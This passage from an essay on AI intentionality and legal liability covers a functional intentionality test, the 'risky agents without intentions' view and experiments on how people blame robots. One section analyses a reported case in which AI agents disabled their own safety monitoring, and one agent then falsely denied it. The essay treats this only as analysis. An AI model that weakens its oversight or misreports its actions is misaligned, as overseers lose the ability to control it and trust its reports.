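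The test is meant to determine how much supervision a system needs. Chiappetta and Mahari worry that when a long chain of actions by an AI system causes harm, the developer may lack the state of mind that the law requires, the user may have been too far from the decision, and the system can't bear legal duties. They also point out that designers can adjust each dimension. Giving a system less memory reduces its temporal commitment, and limiting how far ahead it plans reduces its foresight.

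The average can hide the differences that matter most for tolerated effects. Suppose one system scores 0 on foresight and 4 on the other four dimensions, while another scores 4 on foresight and 3 on the rest. Both average 3.2 and belong in level 3. But the first can't knowingly accept a side effect, because it doesn't anticipate any. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate dimensions when choosing safeguards, and for this purpose the five scores are more useful than the average.

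Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also treats agency as a matter of degree but adds a minimum. A system must have at least some of each of five elements: perception, intent, a sense of what matters in the situation, constraint and feedback. If it lacks any one of them, it isn't an agent, however capable it is otherwise. The Functional Intentionality Test, by contrast, lets a high score on one dimension make up for a zero on another.

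Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system brought about a particular effect intentionally, because the test measures how a system generally behaves, and a careful planner can still have accidents. The builder would presumably reach level 4, yet he cuts the cable unintentionally. A score of 3.2 also doesn't mean that the system's acts are 80 per cent intentional. Chiappetta and Mahari haven't yet scored any real system, and they acknowledge that the levels are provisional, that human raters may disagree, and that a system might behave differently during testing.

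### Risky agents without intentions

The law could instead assign liability without regard to what AI systems intend. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that people could escape liability by using AI programs if liability depends on intention and the programs have none. In American copyright law, for instance, a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, but Ayres and Balkin say that a language model can't infringe wilfully.

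They propose two remedies that the law already uses for people and companies. The first is to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. The second is to judge the people who design, train and use the programs by objective standards, usually reasonable care. If a model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, we should ask whether its makers took reasonable steps to prevent such inventions, as we would with a badly designed product. We shouldn't ask whether the model meant to defame him, or compare it with a careless journalist.

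Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law looks at people's actual states of mind. If speakers could be punished for threats or libels they hadn't realised they were making, many would keep quiet, and public debate would suffer. An AI program has no freedom of speech to protect and won't keep quiet for fear of punishment.

The presumption of intention is even broader than Sidgwick's definition, since it covers effects the agent could have foreseen as well as those it did. Taken literally, it would imply that a delivery robot intends every accident its makers could have predicted. But the presumption matters little in Ayres and Balkin's examples, which depend on whether people took reasonable care. The second remedy is more useful and easier to defend.

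It also doesn't depend on their claim that AI programs lack intentions, which they limit to the programs of 2024. An employer can be liable for harm that an employee does at work, even though employees have intentions. If a company would owe its clients a certain standard of care when using human staff, it's hard to see why it should owe them less when using software, whether or not the software has intentions.

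Legal scholars have since looked for a middle way. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly offers a legal fiction for tracing blame through systems without legal personality. Such proposals matter most for rules that depend on purpose rather than reasonable care.

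The objective approach also raises the question of whether supervision should depend on functional intentionality. A simple program that sets drug doses would score close to zero on functional intentionality but could still kill people, so its score is at most one part of an estimate of the risk.

### Classifying a reported case

In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. In one of the two cases OpenAI disclosed, the agent then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

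The harm in that case was the loss of a safeguard. To classify it, we would need to know what the agent expected and what the change was for. The agent may have weakened the monitoring so that nothing would interrupt its work, changed a setting for some other reason while expecting this to weaken the monitoring, or changed the setting with no idea that it affected the monitoring. The verdicts below assume that the agent has plans and expectations at all.

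| How the agent weakened the monitoring | Only planned effects are intentional | Knowingly accepted effects are too | There is a third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a means of finishing its task | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| As an expected side effect | Unintentional | Intentional | Neither |
| Without knowing | Unintentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |

Anything the agent wrote before making the change would help show what it expected. Researchers could use Ward and colleagues' test to find out whether the agent made the change in order to weaken the monitoring. They would run the task again with the monitoring already weakened and see whether the agent still made the change. A control theorist would also want to know whether the agent could weaken the monitoring reliably or had found a working setting by chance.

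The agent's apparent belief that it had permission doesn't affect the classification. A guard who wrongly thinks he is allowed to switch off an alarm still switches it off intentionally. Calling the behaviour benign doesn't help much either, because an agent that disables a monitor only to finish a routine job has still disabled it as a means, and therefore intentionally on every view in the table. The false denial is harder to interpret. It may show that the agent knew what it had done and was hiding it, but agents also misreport their actions when there is nothing to hide.

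Ayres and Balkin would mainly ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to stop its agents from changing the monitoring, and the answer could be the same for all three rows.

### How people judge AI systems

Most people who hear of such a case will judge the agent much as they judge each other, without running experiments on it. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of Lee Se-dol, the Go champion who played against the program AlphaGo. Lee could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do to win, although Bridewell thinks nothing in the program corresponded to a belief or an intention.

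Experiments suggest that people apply these ideas to machines quite literally. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or an AI-controlled robot knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants attributed similar states of mind to all three and made fairly similar judgements of wrongness and blame. When offered the option of saying that the robot "knew" of the risk only metaphorically, they tended not to take it. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Kneer found that people were also willing to attribute an intention to deceive to a robot, and blamed it for lying as much as they blamed a person.

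These results show how people use the words, and the first story stipulated that the agent knew of the risk, so they are not evidence that real systems know or intend anything. The results also date from before chatbots were in everyday use, and familiarity with chatbots may have changed people's judgements in either direction.

In another study from 2021, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 people about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. Participants were more willing to say that the system knew of the risk when it seemed more sophisticated, and they blamed it more if they thought it knew. The results also suggested that participants shifted some of the blame from the human user to the system as it became more sophisticated. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the user's legal duty of care would stay the same however sophisticated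 the system was.
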